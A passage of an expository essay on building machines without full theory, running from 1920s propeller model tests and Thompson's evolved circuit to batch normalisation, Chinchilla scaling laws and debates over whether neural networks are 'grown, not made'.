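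But they can't all have the same value. Taylor explained why, for any object moving through a fluid, in his 1925 lecture *Some Aspects of the Comparison of Model and Full-Scale Tests*. To match the effect of viscosity, a one-tenth scale model has to move ten times as fast as the original. To match the effect of compression of the air, it has to move at the same speed as the original. To match the effect of gravity, which makes the waves around a ship, it has to move at about a third of that speed. Only the full-sized object meets all these conditions, so if all the effects mattered, model tests would be worthless.

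Taylor, a NACA official, dealt with this problem by asking which effects were small enough to ignore. Gravity hardly matters to a body surrounded by air. The air's compressibility matters little well below the speed of sound, though he noted that some propellers came too close to that speed to ignore it safely. Viscosity had a secondary but not negligible effect on wings, according to tests in a NACA tunnel that could compress the air to twenty atmospheres to make up for a model's small size. Taylor wrote that engineers ultimately have to confirm by experience that their law of comparison is safe, and Durand said much the same.

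Durand and Lesley made a partial check in their own tunnel by testing propellers of the same shape with diameters of 30, 36, 42 and 48 inches. The values of C nearly agreed. The value for the 36-inch model was slightly high, which Durand attributed to a small error in its shape.

So the tests relied on more theory than the phrase "trial and error" suggests. Nobody could derive C from the shape of a blade, but the engineers knew which quantities might affect it and how these could combine, so they could tell which measurements from a model would apply to an aeroplane.

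### The test in flight

The full check came in the summer of 1924, when Lesley supervised flights with five propellers on a Vought VE-7 aeroplane at NACA's laboratory in Virginia. Meanwhile, Durand tested models of the same propellers at Stanford, at a little over a third of full size, with part of a model VE-7 behind them. Durand and Lesley (1926) reported both sets of tests in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*.

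The experimenters could not measure thrust directly in flight. The pilot first glided with the propeller turning just fast enough to give almost no thrust, so that they could calculate the aeroplane's drag from its weight and the angle of the glide. An instrument trailing below on a cable recorded the angle and speed. The pilot then flew at full throttle at speeds from 50 to 135 miles per hour, climbing, level or diving, and they calculated the thrust from the known drag and the new angle. They relied on ground tests of the engine before and after the flights to determine its power, which fell by about 3.5 percent between the tests.

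In flight, both the thrust and the power were 6 to 10 percent higher than the model tests predicted, a difference Durand and Lesley thought too consistent to be accidental. But the efficiencies agreed closely, because efficiency depends on thrust divided by power, and if both are 8 percent too low, the errors cancel. A designer who used the models to choose the more efficient of two propellers would probably have chosen well, but one who needed the exact thrust would have been off by several percent.

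Engineers kept trying to improve both the tests and the theory. Weick and Wood (1928) described a tunnel with an air stream twenty feet wide, which NACA had built mainly to test full-sized propellers because it did not find models entirely satisfactory. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, a NACA study, used the data from those earlier tests to investigate how propellers work. It compared the speed of the air stream behind a propeller with the speed of the blade tips, both as multiples of the speed of flight. Under flight conditions, the plotted points lay on a straight line whose slope depended mainly on the effective width of the blades.

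### A blacksmith and two bicycle makers

Thomas Davenport, a Vermont blacksmith with little schooling and no training in electromagnetism, knew far less theory than Durand. Baird (2002), in *Thing Knowledge*, describes how Davenport built an electric motor after seeing a demonstration of an electromagnet by the physicist Joseph Henry. An electromagnet is iron wound with wire, and it pulls on other iron only while a current flows. To keep a wheel turning, the current has to switch as the wheel goes round, so that the magnets pull it onwards instead of holding it still. Davenport worked this out and patented his motor in 1837. It could drive a printing press, but it failed commercially, largely because there were no good batteries to run it.

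Baird argues that the motor contains knowledge of electromagnetism, just as a theory does, but in wire and iron instead of words. He counts a device as knowledge if it does its job reliably. People can use a true theory or a working device without knowing how anyone arrived at it. His example is a light-sensing tube that engineers built into instruments for analysing metal. Many users may not have known how the instruments sensed light, but they could depend on the results.

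This is a generous use of the word "knowledge". A motor doesn't contain a prediction of what would happen with twice as many turns of wire, though a person can add the turns and find out. But Baird is right that Davenport wasn't just guessing. On Baird's account, Davenport saw from Henry's magnet how iron, wire and current affect one another, and worked out new arrangements in his mind before building them. He could predict, without equations, some of what a machine would do before it was built, which is a modest kind of generative understanding.

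Other people knew theory that Davenport did not. André-Marie Ampère had published a mathematical theory of the forces between electric currents in the 1820s. Davenport's story therefore shows that an inventor can do without a theory that others have, which is different from building something that nobody can explain.

The Wright brothers, by contrast, looked for a theory before they made their propellers. McDaniel writes in *1903 Wright Propellers* that they expected to borrow one from the US Navy, which had used propellers for decades, and were astonished to find that its method was "cut and try". So in January 1903 they built a wind tunnel and tested propellers 28 inches long. Wilbur's main conclusion was that a propeller is a wing that travels along a spiral, with its lift pointing forwards as thrust instead of upwards.

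Wilbur's first full-sized propellers based on the theory fell short of the 90 pounds of thrust he had calculated the aeroplane needed to fly at 24 miles per hour. He decided that their pitch was too steep and carved a new pair with wider tips and an adjusted pitch. The brothers could not test these until they had assembled the aeroplane at Kitty Hawk, where the pair gave 120 to 130 pounds and turned 66 percent of the engine's power into thrust. Those figures are respectable even beside those of Durand's later models, although the best of his models did better in a laboratory. Miley, Ash and colleagues (2002), in *Propeller Performance Tests of Wright Brothers' "Bent-End" Propellers*, tested reproductions of a later Wright design and confirmed that it was effective.

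### The alchemy quarrel

Machine-learning researchers argued over the same question in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, then at Google, said in a speech that their field had become alchemy. He was accepting an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main conferences, for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years before. He granted that alchemists had made real advances, including in metalworking and dyes. But they had also believed they could turn lead into gold, and he thought such methods were no longer good enough once people were using machine learning in healthcare and public debate. He asked for simple experiments and theorems that would show why the standard techniques worked.

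Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that understanding is good but so is inventing new methods, and that in the history of technology, invention has almost always come before theory. He listed the lens and the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He argued that this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they have become important in practice.

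He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. He argued that researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years partly because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good answer, although in practice it often did. In his view, they had turned instead to methods with better proofs but worse results.

LeCun's history is partly right. The steam engine is his best example, since Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water from mines a century before Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. The telescope is less clear-cut, because scholars had studied light and vision for centuries before it appeared in 1608, and Johannes Kepler explained how its lenses worked within three years. The Wrights flew their aeroplane in 1903, when the general theory of wings was still immature, but they would not make its propellers until they had some account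 of how propellers worked.

The last two examples depend on which theory one has in mind. Radio came before information theory, which sets limits on how much a channel can carry, but after James Clerk Maxwell's equations. Heinrich Hertz first produced radio waves in the 1880s to test those equations. Universities set up computer science departments only after computers existed, but Alan Turing had described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone built an electronic one. The list does show that useful machines often appear before the theory that explains them best, but "almost always" is too strong, and the inventors usually had some other theory to work with.

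The propeller tests also partly support each side of the quarrel between LeCun and Rahimi. Durand and Lesley had no adequate theory of blades, as LeCun would point out, but they still did the careful testing Rahimi was asking for. They changed one feature at a time, published the whole table, and retested their models when they found an error.

### Did earlier engineers have more to go on?

One objection to LeCun's comparison is that engineers who lacked a theory of their machine could still rely on natural science. Durand did not know how air flows round a blade, but he knew Newton's laws, the density of air and the speed of sound. This knowledge let him list fifteen things that might matter and then shorten the list.

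In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) describes how he and his colleagues at a NACA laboratory tested two triangular wings at one and a half times the speed of sound in the late 1940s. A new theory, which left out friction, implied that a wing would have less drag if its thickest part were nearer the front. But the wing that was thickest a fifth of the way back had more drag than the one that was thickest halfway back.

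They suspected friction, because they knew that the thin layer of air next to a wing can flow smoothly or turbulently, and that turbulent flow causes more drag. To see which kind of flow each wing had, they borrowed a British method. They coated the wings with a liquid that was mainly glycerine, ran the tunnel until the coating dried where the flow was turbulent, and dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck where the surface was still wet. The flow was smooth over about three quarters of the wing that was thickest in the middle, but over only about a quarter of the other wing. The pressures that gave that other wing its advantage in theory also made the air turbulent, and the extra friction more than cancelled the gain.

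When the result surprised them, Vincenti's group already had a plausible cause in mind and a way to look for it. People who train neural networks have less knowledge to help them explain a surprising result. They know a network's arithmetic exactly, but the outcome also depends on the data, and they have no established science of photographs or English prose with which to work out which features of the data matter. They can still use parameter variation. Scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size, data or computation, are a modern form of it. But people who train networks have less reason than Durand had to expect a pattern found in small models to hold in large ones.

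Watt could rely on the physics of air pressure long before Carnot explained the limits of his engine, while the theory of deep learning still covers only part of what its practitioners do. This difference makes the historical comparison less reassuring, but it does not show that deep learning is alchemy, since Smeaton and Davenport also had little theory and still built things that worked.

### Batch normalisation

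One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy had introduced in 2015 in *Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift*. Chatbots now mostly use related methods that don't average over a batch. But almost every leading image classifier of its day used batch normalisation, and researchers have studied unusually closely why it worked.

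Suppose a neuron outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 for a training batch of four pictures. Batch normalisation subtracts their average, 5, and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of spread, here about 2.24. The results are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies them by one adjustable number and adds another, so that training can set a different scale if that works better. Networks with this step learned much faster. In one comparison, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of an earlier classifier in a fourteenth of the training steps.

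They explained this by what they called internal covariate shift. While one layer is learning, the layer before it is learning too, so the later layer's inputs keep changing and it has to keep adapting. They argued that batch normalisation helps by holding the average and spread of those inputs steady. The explanation sounds reasonable and many people repeated it, but Rahimi complained that nobody had shown it to be true.

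Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They added random noise just after each batch normalisation step in a network. The noise had a non-zero average, and its average and spread changed at every step of training, so each layer again received shifting inputs. If batch normalisation helped by keeping those inputs steady, the noise should have removed the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and better than one without batch normalisation, even though its inputs were less steady than those in the network without it. The researchers also measured internal covariate shift in another way, by how much a change to the earlier layers altered the direction in which a later layer's weights should move, and found that batch normalisation often did not reduce it.

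The experiment rules out the simple version of the 2015 explanation, in which the layers learn well because their inputs stay the same. A defender could reply that it does not rule out every version, because each normalising step removes some of the noise added before it.

An invention's success does not prove its inventor's theory. Baird mentions M. S. Livingston, who worked on the cyclotron, a machine that drives particles round in a magnetic field. Livingston thought the field should be uniform, so he fixed pieces of metal to the magnet to even out what he took for irregularities. The metal did focus the beam, but he was wrong about why. An explanation that was probably mistaken likewise helped Ioffe and Szegedy find something that worked.

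Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change. A long step of gradient descent may raise the error if the slope of the error changes abruptly, so a more gradual change in slope lets the network take longer steps safely and learn faster. Johan Bjorck and colleagues, in *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018), also found that the benefit came mainly from longer steps, and suggested that these help the network do well on new data.

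Smoothness cannot be the full explanation, however. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), Greg Yang and colleagues showed that in very deep networks of a plain design, batch normalisation makes the slopes enormous at the start of training, so the networks are hard to train. Most successful deep classifiers avoid this with shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to its output. In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020), Soham De and Samuel Smith found that batch normalisation in such networks makes each block's own contribution small compared with what comes through the shortcut, so at the start of training a very deep network behaves much like a shallow one, which is easier to train.

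If De and Smith were right, making the blocks' contributions small in some other way should give much of the benefit of batch normalisation. They tried this by multiplying each block's output by an adjustable number that started at zero, and very deep networks then trained without any normalisation. A year later, in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021), Andrew Brock, De, Smith and Karen Simonyan combined this approach with a limit on the size of each training step and matched the best normalised classifiers of the time. Engineers who had only measured how well batch normalisation worked could have decided whether to keep it, but they would not have known how to replace it.

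## What do the people who train a neural network know about it?

Engineers who train a neural network decide what counts as success and define a score to measure it. A search then uses that score to find the weights. An electronics experiment from the 1990s clearly shows this division of labour, because the engineer left almost everything except the scoring to a search.

### A circuit that nobody drew

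Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, reported the first circuit evolved directly on a reconfigurable chip. He wanted the circuit to hold its output at 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and at zero for the other. Engineers would normally time the tone against a clock, but he provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell of the chip reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, over 100,000 times as long.

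The chip was a grid of simple logic cells, and Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of it. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and which neighbours it took inputs from. A computer started with fifty random strings, loaded each into the chip in turn, and fed the resulting circuit ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order. A circuit scored higher the more its average output differed between the two tones. The computer then kept the best string and bred 49 new ones from the population. It favoured high scorers as parents, usually spliced two of them together, and flipped an average of two or three bits in each child.

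The computer repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project. The best circuit in the first generation output 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100.

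Thompson's skill went largely into scoring the circuits. His earlier attempts failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as "on", so a slightly better circuit scored no higher than a bad one. He also had to adjust the formula so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output scored zero. Without that adjustment, small measurement quirks gave such circuits a little credit, and the search got stuck on them.

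The finished circuit was hard to explain. Thompson's program froze cells one at a time at a constant value and left each one frozen if the score did not drop. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he froze them. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. Researchers who later studied the circuit worked out how most of it turned small differences in timing into a steady output. The unconnected cells lay beside wires where the exact delay was critical. But the circuit seemed completely inactive during each pulse of the tone, and the researchers could not determine how it registered the pulse's length.

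The circuit worked well under the conditions in which the search had tested it. It worked across the ten-degree range of laboratory temperatures during the run, but its output became unsteady when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved the same design elsewhere on the chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. After another 100 generations in the new place, the search found a perfect circuit again, without anyone having to understand what had gone wrong.

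Engineers who train a neural network also use a score and a search, usually gradient descent, instead of a design drawing. Unlike Thompson's circuit, which exploited physical effects that nobody had described, a neural network is arithmetic, and its engineers can look up every operation. If they still can't explain what it does, they must be missing something other than a hidden physical effect.

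### Where the information comes from

Lillicrap and Kording think the missing explanation may be too long for anyone to give. The code for training a network can be short because it contains only principles, but the millions of weights also store what the network has learned from its data.

How much information the weights have to hold depends on the task. Three rules cover noughts and crosses, but in Go any small set of rules leaves out most of what a strong player knows. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably likely games of Go at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰. If each rule eliminated half of the remaining games, it would take more than 5,000 rules to leave only one.

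The everyday world may be worse, because much of it is a collection of separate facts. Their example is balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. Someone who had never come across balloons couldn't work this out from any principle. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, and they know a lot about each. A system that matches human performance has to store much of this somewhere.

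Lillicrap and Kording had some evidence from attempts to compress networks. Researchers could not readily compress a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, though Lillicrap and Kording noted a possible exception. Even the compressed versions made no sense to a human reader. This supports their argument but doesn't prove it, because a short description could exist that nobody has found.

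A system that takes a long time to describe can still be understandable. A telephone directory doesn't compress into a few rules either, since nobody can derive one person's number from another's, but anyone can understand how it works because all the entries follow the same plan. A network might similarly hold an enormous number of facts and retrieve them in a few ways that people could learn. The argument about balloons shows that the contents must be long, but not that the mechanism that uses them must be long too.

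Later work supports only part of the argument. Researchers have recovered pieces of the mechanism in some networks, as the next section describes, so trained weights can sometimes be partly read. But writing down the whole function still looks hopeless. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) invite readers to try writing a formula that tells dogs from cats using the pixels of a picture. They remark that people invented deep learning because such functions are so hard to express.

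The blogger SE Gyges goes further than Lillicrap and Kording, predicting in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that the better a system becomes at using every part of itself, the closer its only correct explanation will come to being the whole system. That may be true of a network that wastes nothing, but nobody has shown that real networks are close to that limit.

### Forecasting the average error

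Before a large training run, engineers can't predict the weights, but they can predict the loss, or average error, surprisingly well. They train many small networks, fit a scaling law to the results, and use it to estimate the loss of a network too expensive to train more than once.

The best-known example is the Chinchilla formula, from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

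L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A network that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

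Each term accounts for a different source of error. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to the results of more than 400 networks, the largest with about 16 billion parameters.

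They then trained a network called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The constants they published were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870 = 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520 = 0.163. The predicted loss is therefore

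L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven for the correct token.

Engineers mainly use the formula to decide how to divide a given amount of computation between the size of the network and the amount of training text. Training takes computation roughly proportional to N times D, so an engineer can halve the network and double the text while using about the same amount. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had earlier recommended using most of any extra computation to enlarge the network. With ten times the computation, they would have made the network 5.5 times larger and given it only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, which in this case means by a factor of roughly 3.2 each.

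To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind network with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, it averaged 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher.

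Kaplan's team had also fitted power laws to a large number of careful measurements. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the team's error came partly from how it handled the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Engineers normally reduce this rate as training proceeds, but Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, regardless of length. The losses recorded partway through a run were therefore higher than they would have been if the run had been planned to stop there. This made shorter training look worse than it was and distorted the team's estimate of how much additional text would help. Several of the largest networks of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens each, too few for their size by Chinchilla's standard.

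### Correcting the formula

The published constants were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from a graph, working out each network's loss from the colour of its dot. They fitted the same formula to these results and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

They found two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical amount of text because β is an exponent on a very large number. Their fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The original team confirmed this. The early stopping also made the published margins of error far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such margins would have required about 600,000 training runs.

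With the new constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97. The total is only about 2 percent higher than before, but its parts have changed much more. The data term is less than half its former size, and E, the loss of an ideal predictor, has risen by more than the data term fell.

The corrected constants change the advice on how to divide a training budget between parameters and text. With either set of constants, doubling Chinchilla's parameters would lower the loss by about 0.0175. Doubling its text would lower the loss by 0.029 with the published constants, but by only 0.017 with the corrected ones. A budget is well divided when a little more of either would help about equally, so the corrected formula implies that Chinchilla, at 20 tokens per parameter, was close to the best balance. The published formula implied that the best balance was about 70 tokens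 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues still built a well-balanced network because they had estimated the balance in two other ways that did not rely on these constants.

The formula remains a standard reference, although researchers have found better fits. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the Chinchilla fitting method as widely used and examines the Rashomon effect in scaling laws, where different models fit the same data about equally well. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) obtains nearly the same constants as Besiroglu and colleagues but calls the formula's fit "relatively poor". A small neural network trained to predict the losses did better on results held out at random. But that test favours flexible methods because the held-out runs were similar in scale to the others, whereas engineers need the formula mainly for runs much larger than any they have done.

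*Skaling* (2026) tests extrapolation with a new formula. In one comparison at the farthest range, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times the new formula's, while in another the two nearly tied. So a forecast's accuracy depends on which small runs the engineer has done as well as on the formula.

Developers also no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A company serving millions of users may prefer a smaller network that costs less to run, and train it for longer to make up for its size. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

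A scaling law lets engineers predict the loss for sizes they haven't tried, but they can't derive the curve. Their knowledge is something like that of a technician who tests a beam at several spans and notices that the sag grows with the cube of the length. Simon and colleagues report that no method reliably predicts the exponents from the data and the architecture. So an engineer who changes the training text has to measure again.

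### Why a lower average does not reveal the abilities

No one can tell from a forecast loss of 1.97 whether the network will be able to add three-digit numbers. The loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, and very little of that text tests any one ability.

Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a network's probability for the correct answer rises from 10 percent to 90 percent. The loss on those tokens falls by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. The average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00022, about a hundredth of the drop Chinchilla would get from doubling its parameters. A network could therefore go from nearly always failing at arithmetic to nearly always succeeding without a visible change in its average loss. Two networks with the same average loss could also differ greatly at arithmetic, if the one that was worse at it was slightly better at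 punctuation.

Even when performance on each token improves smoothly, success at a whole task may not. A network that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, completes the task 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it completes the task 60 percent of the time. Someone who correctly forecast the improvement per token could still be surprised by the improvement on whole tasks, especially without knowing how many steps a task takes or whether the errors are independent.

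The forecast is still informative about abilities in general. Chinchilla's designers expected a lower loss, and the network did better on most of the tasks they tried, but they had to test it to find out which tasks improved and by how much. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott observes that developers have only hypotheses about which abilities will develop as a network learns to predict text, and why. He imagines engineers who adjust a machine of cogs and levers until it gives off the right pattern of exhaust fumes, and who are surprised to find that it can drive. The engineers know exactly what they rewarded, which did not include driving.

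### Nothing hidden, but a great deal going on

Simon and colleagues believe that researchers will be able to predict much more than the average error. They argue that training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because any of it is hidden. Engineers choose the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and they can read every training example and record every weight at every step. Few sciences have such complete access to their subject. But billions of weights affect one another as they change in response to data that nobody knows how to describe simply.

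They propose a theory called learning mechanics, which would describe training roughly as physics describes the motion of a large number of particles. It would predict overall quantities, such as the loss, rather than individual weights. Lillicrap and Kording had been sceptical of a similar comparison for brains. They wrote that temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose the effects of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime. The two positions are compatible, because Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a compact description could do what the brain does, such as recognising a balloon, and learning mechanics would not have to perform the network's tasks.

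Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. One is that researchers can fully solve some simplified networks, such as deep linear networks, in which each neuron only multiplies and adds, without the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the simplest case, two weights, a and b, multiply the input in turn, and their product has to reach some target s. Each weight changes at a rate that depends on the other, so if both start near zero, they grow slowly at first and then quickly. Their growth rate is also proportional to s. If a larger network of this kind starts with small enough weights and has to learn two separate patterns, one four times as strong as the other, it learns the stronger one three or four times sooner. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler patterns first.

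Further evidence comes from studying theoretical networks of infinite width, in which each layer has infinitely many neurons. This assumption makes the mathematics easier, just as the gas laws assume a huge number of particles and still work for a real bottle of gas. Researchers study two kinds of limit, which differ in how the network's starting weights shrink as it gets wider. In the "lazy" limit, each weight hardly moves during training, but the tiny changes add up to a new output that researchers can calculate. In the "rich" limit, the neurons change what they respond to during training, as they often do in real networks, and this is much harder to analyse.

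Researchers have also discovered simple laws by measurement, which is a further reason for optimism. Scaling laws are the most important. Another law concerns sharpness, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss depends on one weight, w, through ½cw², where c is the sharpness. A gradient step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηc. If η is 0.1 and c is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w swings back and forth but settles at zero. If c is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and the swings grow. The boundary is c = 2/η, which is 20 here. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the sharpness of real networks rose to about 2/η and stayed there, although one might expect training either to stay well below this limit or to fail. Researchers can now explain fairly well why the sharpness stops rising there, but they can't yet explain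 why it rises in the first place in realistic networks.

The evidence also includes similarities between networks built in different ways. Some image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text also seem to organise what they learn more similarly as they improve, although this result depends on how researchers measure similarity. If many kinds of network reach similar solutions, the cause may be something they share, such as the structure of the data.

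### Settings that carry over from small networks to large ones

The remaining evidence is the most useful to engineers, who have to choose settings called hyperparameters, including the learning rate, before training. They can try dozens of learning rates on a small network, but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train. In networks set up the usual way, the best learning rate gets smaller as the network gets wider, so engineers can't copy it from the small network to the large one.

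A rough calculation shows why wider layers need smaller learning rates. Suppose a neuron receives inputs from n others, and a training step moves each of its n weights by about η, the learning rate, in whichever direction raises the neuron's output. (Many popular learning rules move every weight by a similar amount.) The changes all push the same way, so the neuron's output changes by an amount proportional to ηn. If the layer becomes 32 times wider, the same η changes the output 32 times as much, which may ruin training. Dividing η by 32 keeps the change about the same. If a learning rate of 0.0032 works best for a layer 256 neurons wide, the best rate at 8,192 neurons should be about 0.0001.

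Greg Yang and colleagues developed the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which specifies how the learning rates and starting weights in each part of a network should depend on its width. It keeps the network in the rich regime, where neurons keep adapting however wide the network gets. In tests on transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, the best settings stayed nearly constant across widths with μP but shifted without it. Engineers can therefore search for settings on a small, cheap network and apply them to a large one.

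This is generative understanding on a modest scale. With the theory, engineers know what to change in a network they haven't built yet, and why. In some ways it does for learning rates what the advance ratio did for propellers. But Simon and colleagues admit that the mathematics strictly applies only as width goes to infinity, and that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use. The theory also gives only the rule for adjusting the learning rate, so engineers still have to find the best starting value by trial.

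### How strong is the case for a theory?

Simon and colleagues answer several objections, including the complaint that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without success. They reply that the most interesting networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that many more people now work on the problem. This is a reason to expect faster progress, but not to expect that it will lead to a single theory.

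A more serious objection is that the networks people can analyse are primitive compared with chatbots. The paper accepts that a full account of chatbots is a long way off, but argues that theories of small parts are already useful. Its examples are the transfer of settings, some newer learning rules, and methods for tracing a network's output back to particular training examples. It also accepts that a theory of data is necessary, but argues that a theory of learning is too. Some people care only about what a model finally does, and the paper replies that a science can have several levels. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks its biology, and the study of behaviour its psychology.

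They also consider that AI systems might work out the theory before people do. They expect people and AI systems to make the discoveries together, and they argue that people can oversee AI only if they can read the theory themselves. This argument holds even if their expectation is wrong, because human overseers would have to trust the machine if only a machine could follow the theory.

A critical reviewer of the paper admired the work but found the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. The reviewer said that most learning mechanics has explained phenomena people already knew about, and that engineers who train chatbots say they have had little use for it. The reviewer accepted the transfer of settings as an exception, but noted that researchers could have found such rules by experiment or with a simple model like the calculation above. A theory of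 overall quantities would also never explain what a particular network has learned to do.

That last criticism is fair, though Simon and colleagues don't promise otherwise. They write that the theory shouldn't try to describe everything and concede that theory still plays little part in everyday practice. Their title is stronger than their argument supports. They have good evidence that researchers will be able to predict more about training, perhaps including the exponents of scaling laws. Even with such a theory, a hospital might still be unable to find out why its network misread one scan.

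### Grown or made?

People often summarize this situation by saying that neural networks are "grown, not made". The slogan is associated with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI with present methods would lead to human extinction. A common reply is that engineers must understand exactly what they write down, or they could not write it.

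Gyges accepts that neural networks are matrices, gradient descent is calculus, and the objective is a formula, so the people who write the code must know what all of these are. But Gyges says we understand very little about the result of training. No one can read the training code and work out what poem a chatbot will write. Calling the finished network "just statistics" is accurate but unhelpful.

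Engineers may not fully understand even the code they write. They know what operations they have told the computer to perform, but they often find out how those operations affect training only by trying them. The inventors of batch normalisation, for example, specified every operation exactly but were probably wrong about why it helped.

Trott has mixed feelings about the slogan. A developer chooses the data and the architecture but not the internal mechanisms, much as a gardener chooses the soil, the water and the depth of the seed but doesn't shape the leaves. The metaphor is a quick way to explain how people can produce something without fully understanding it, but it doesn't identify which parts they fail to understand. Trott prefers to say directly that engineers know what they train a network to do and how they train it, but don't always know why it ends up doing other things, or how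 it does them.

The comparison with plants also greatly understates developers' control over a network, and it overstates how well they can predict what the network will do. Developers can save a network at any stage of training, go back to it, change one aspect of the training and run the rest again, while a gardener can't return a plant to an earlier stage of growth. Developers can also read every number inside the network. But a gardener who plants a tomato seed knows that it will produce tomatoes, because people have grown them for centuries. A developer who trains a larger network than anyone has trained before can forecast its loss, but has to wait to find out much of what it can do.

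So developers make the training recipe, while the weights can reasonably be called "grown". The slogan is false if it means that developers know nothing in advance, because they can predict the loss and, increasingly, which settings will work. But the reply doesn't address the worry behind the slogan, which is about what the finished network will do. A developer asked why a chatbot gave one customer dangerous advice could hand over the code, the data and all the weights and still not have explained it.

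## Can the workings of a finished network be recovered?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the mechanism of a trained network from its weights and internal activity. They record what the neurons do on many inputs, look for patterns, and change parts of the network to see what happens. They have trouble telling whether they have found the real mechanism, because they have no design to compare it with. Neuroscientists have the same trouble with brains. So Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a microprocessor whose design people already understood completely.

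### A chip with one broken transistor

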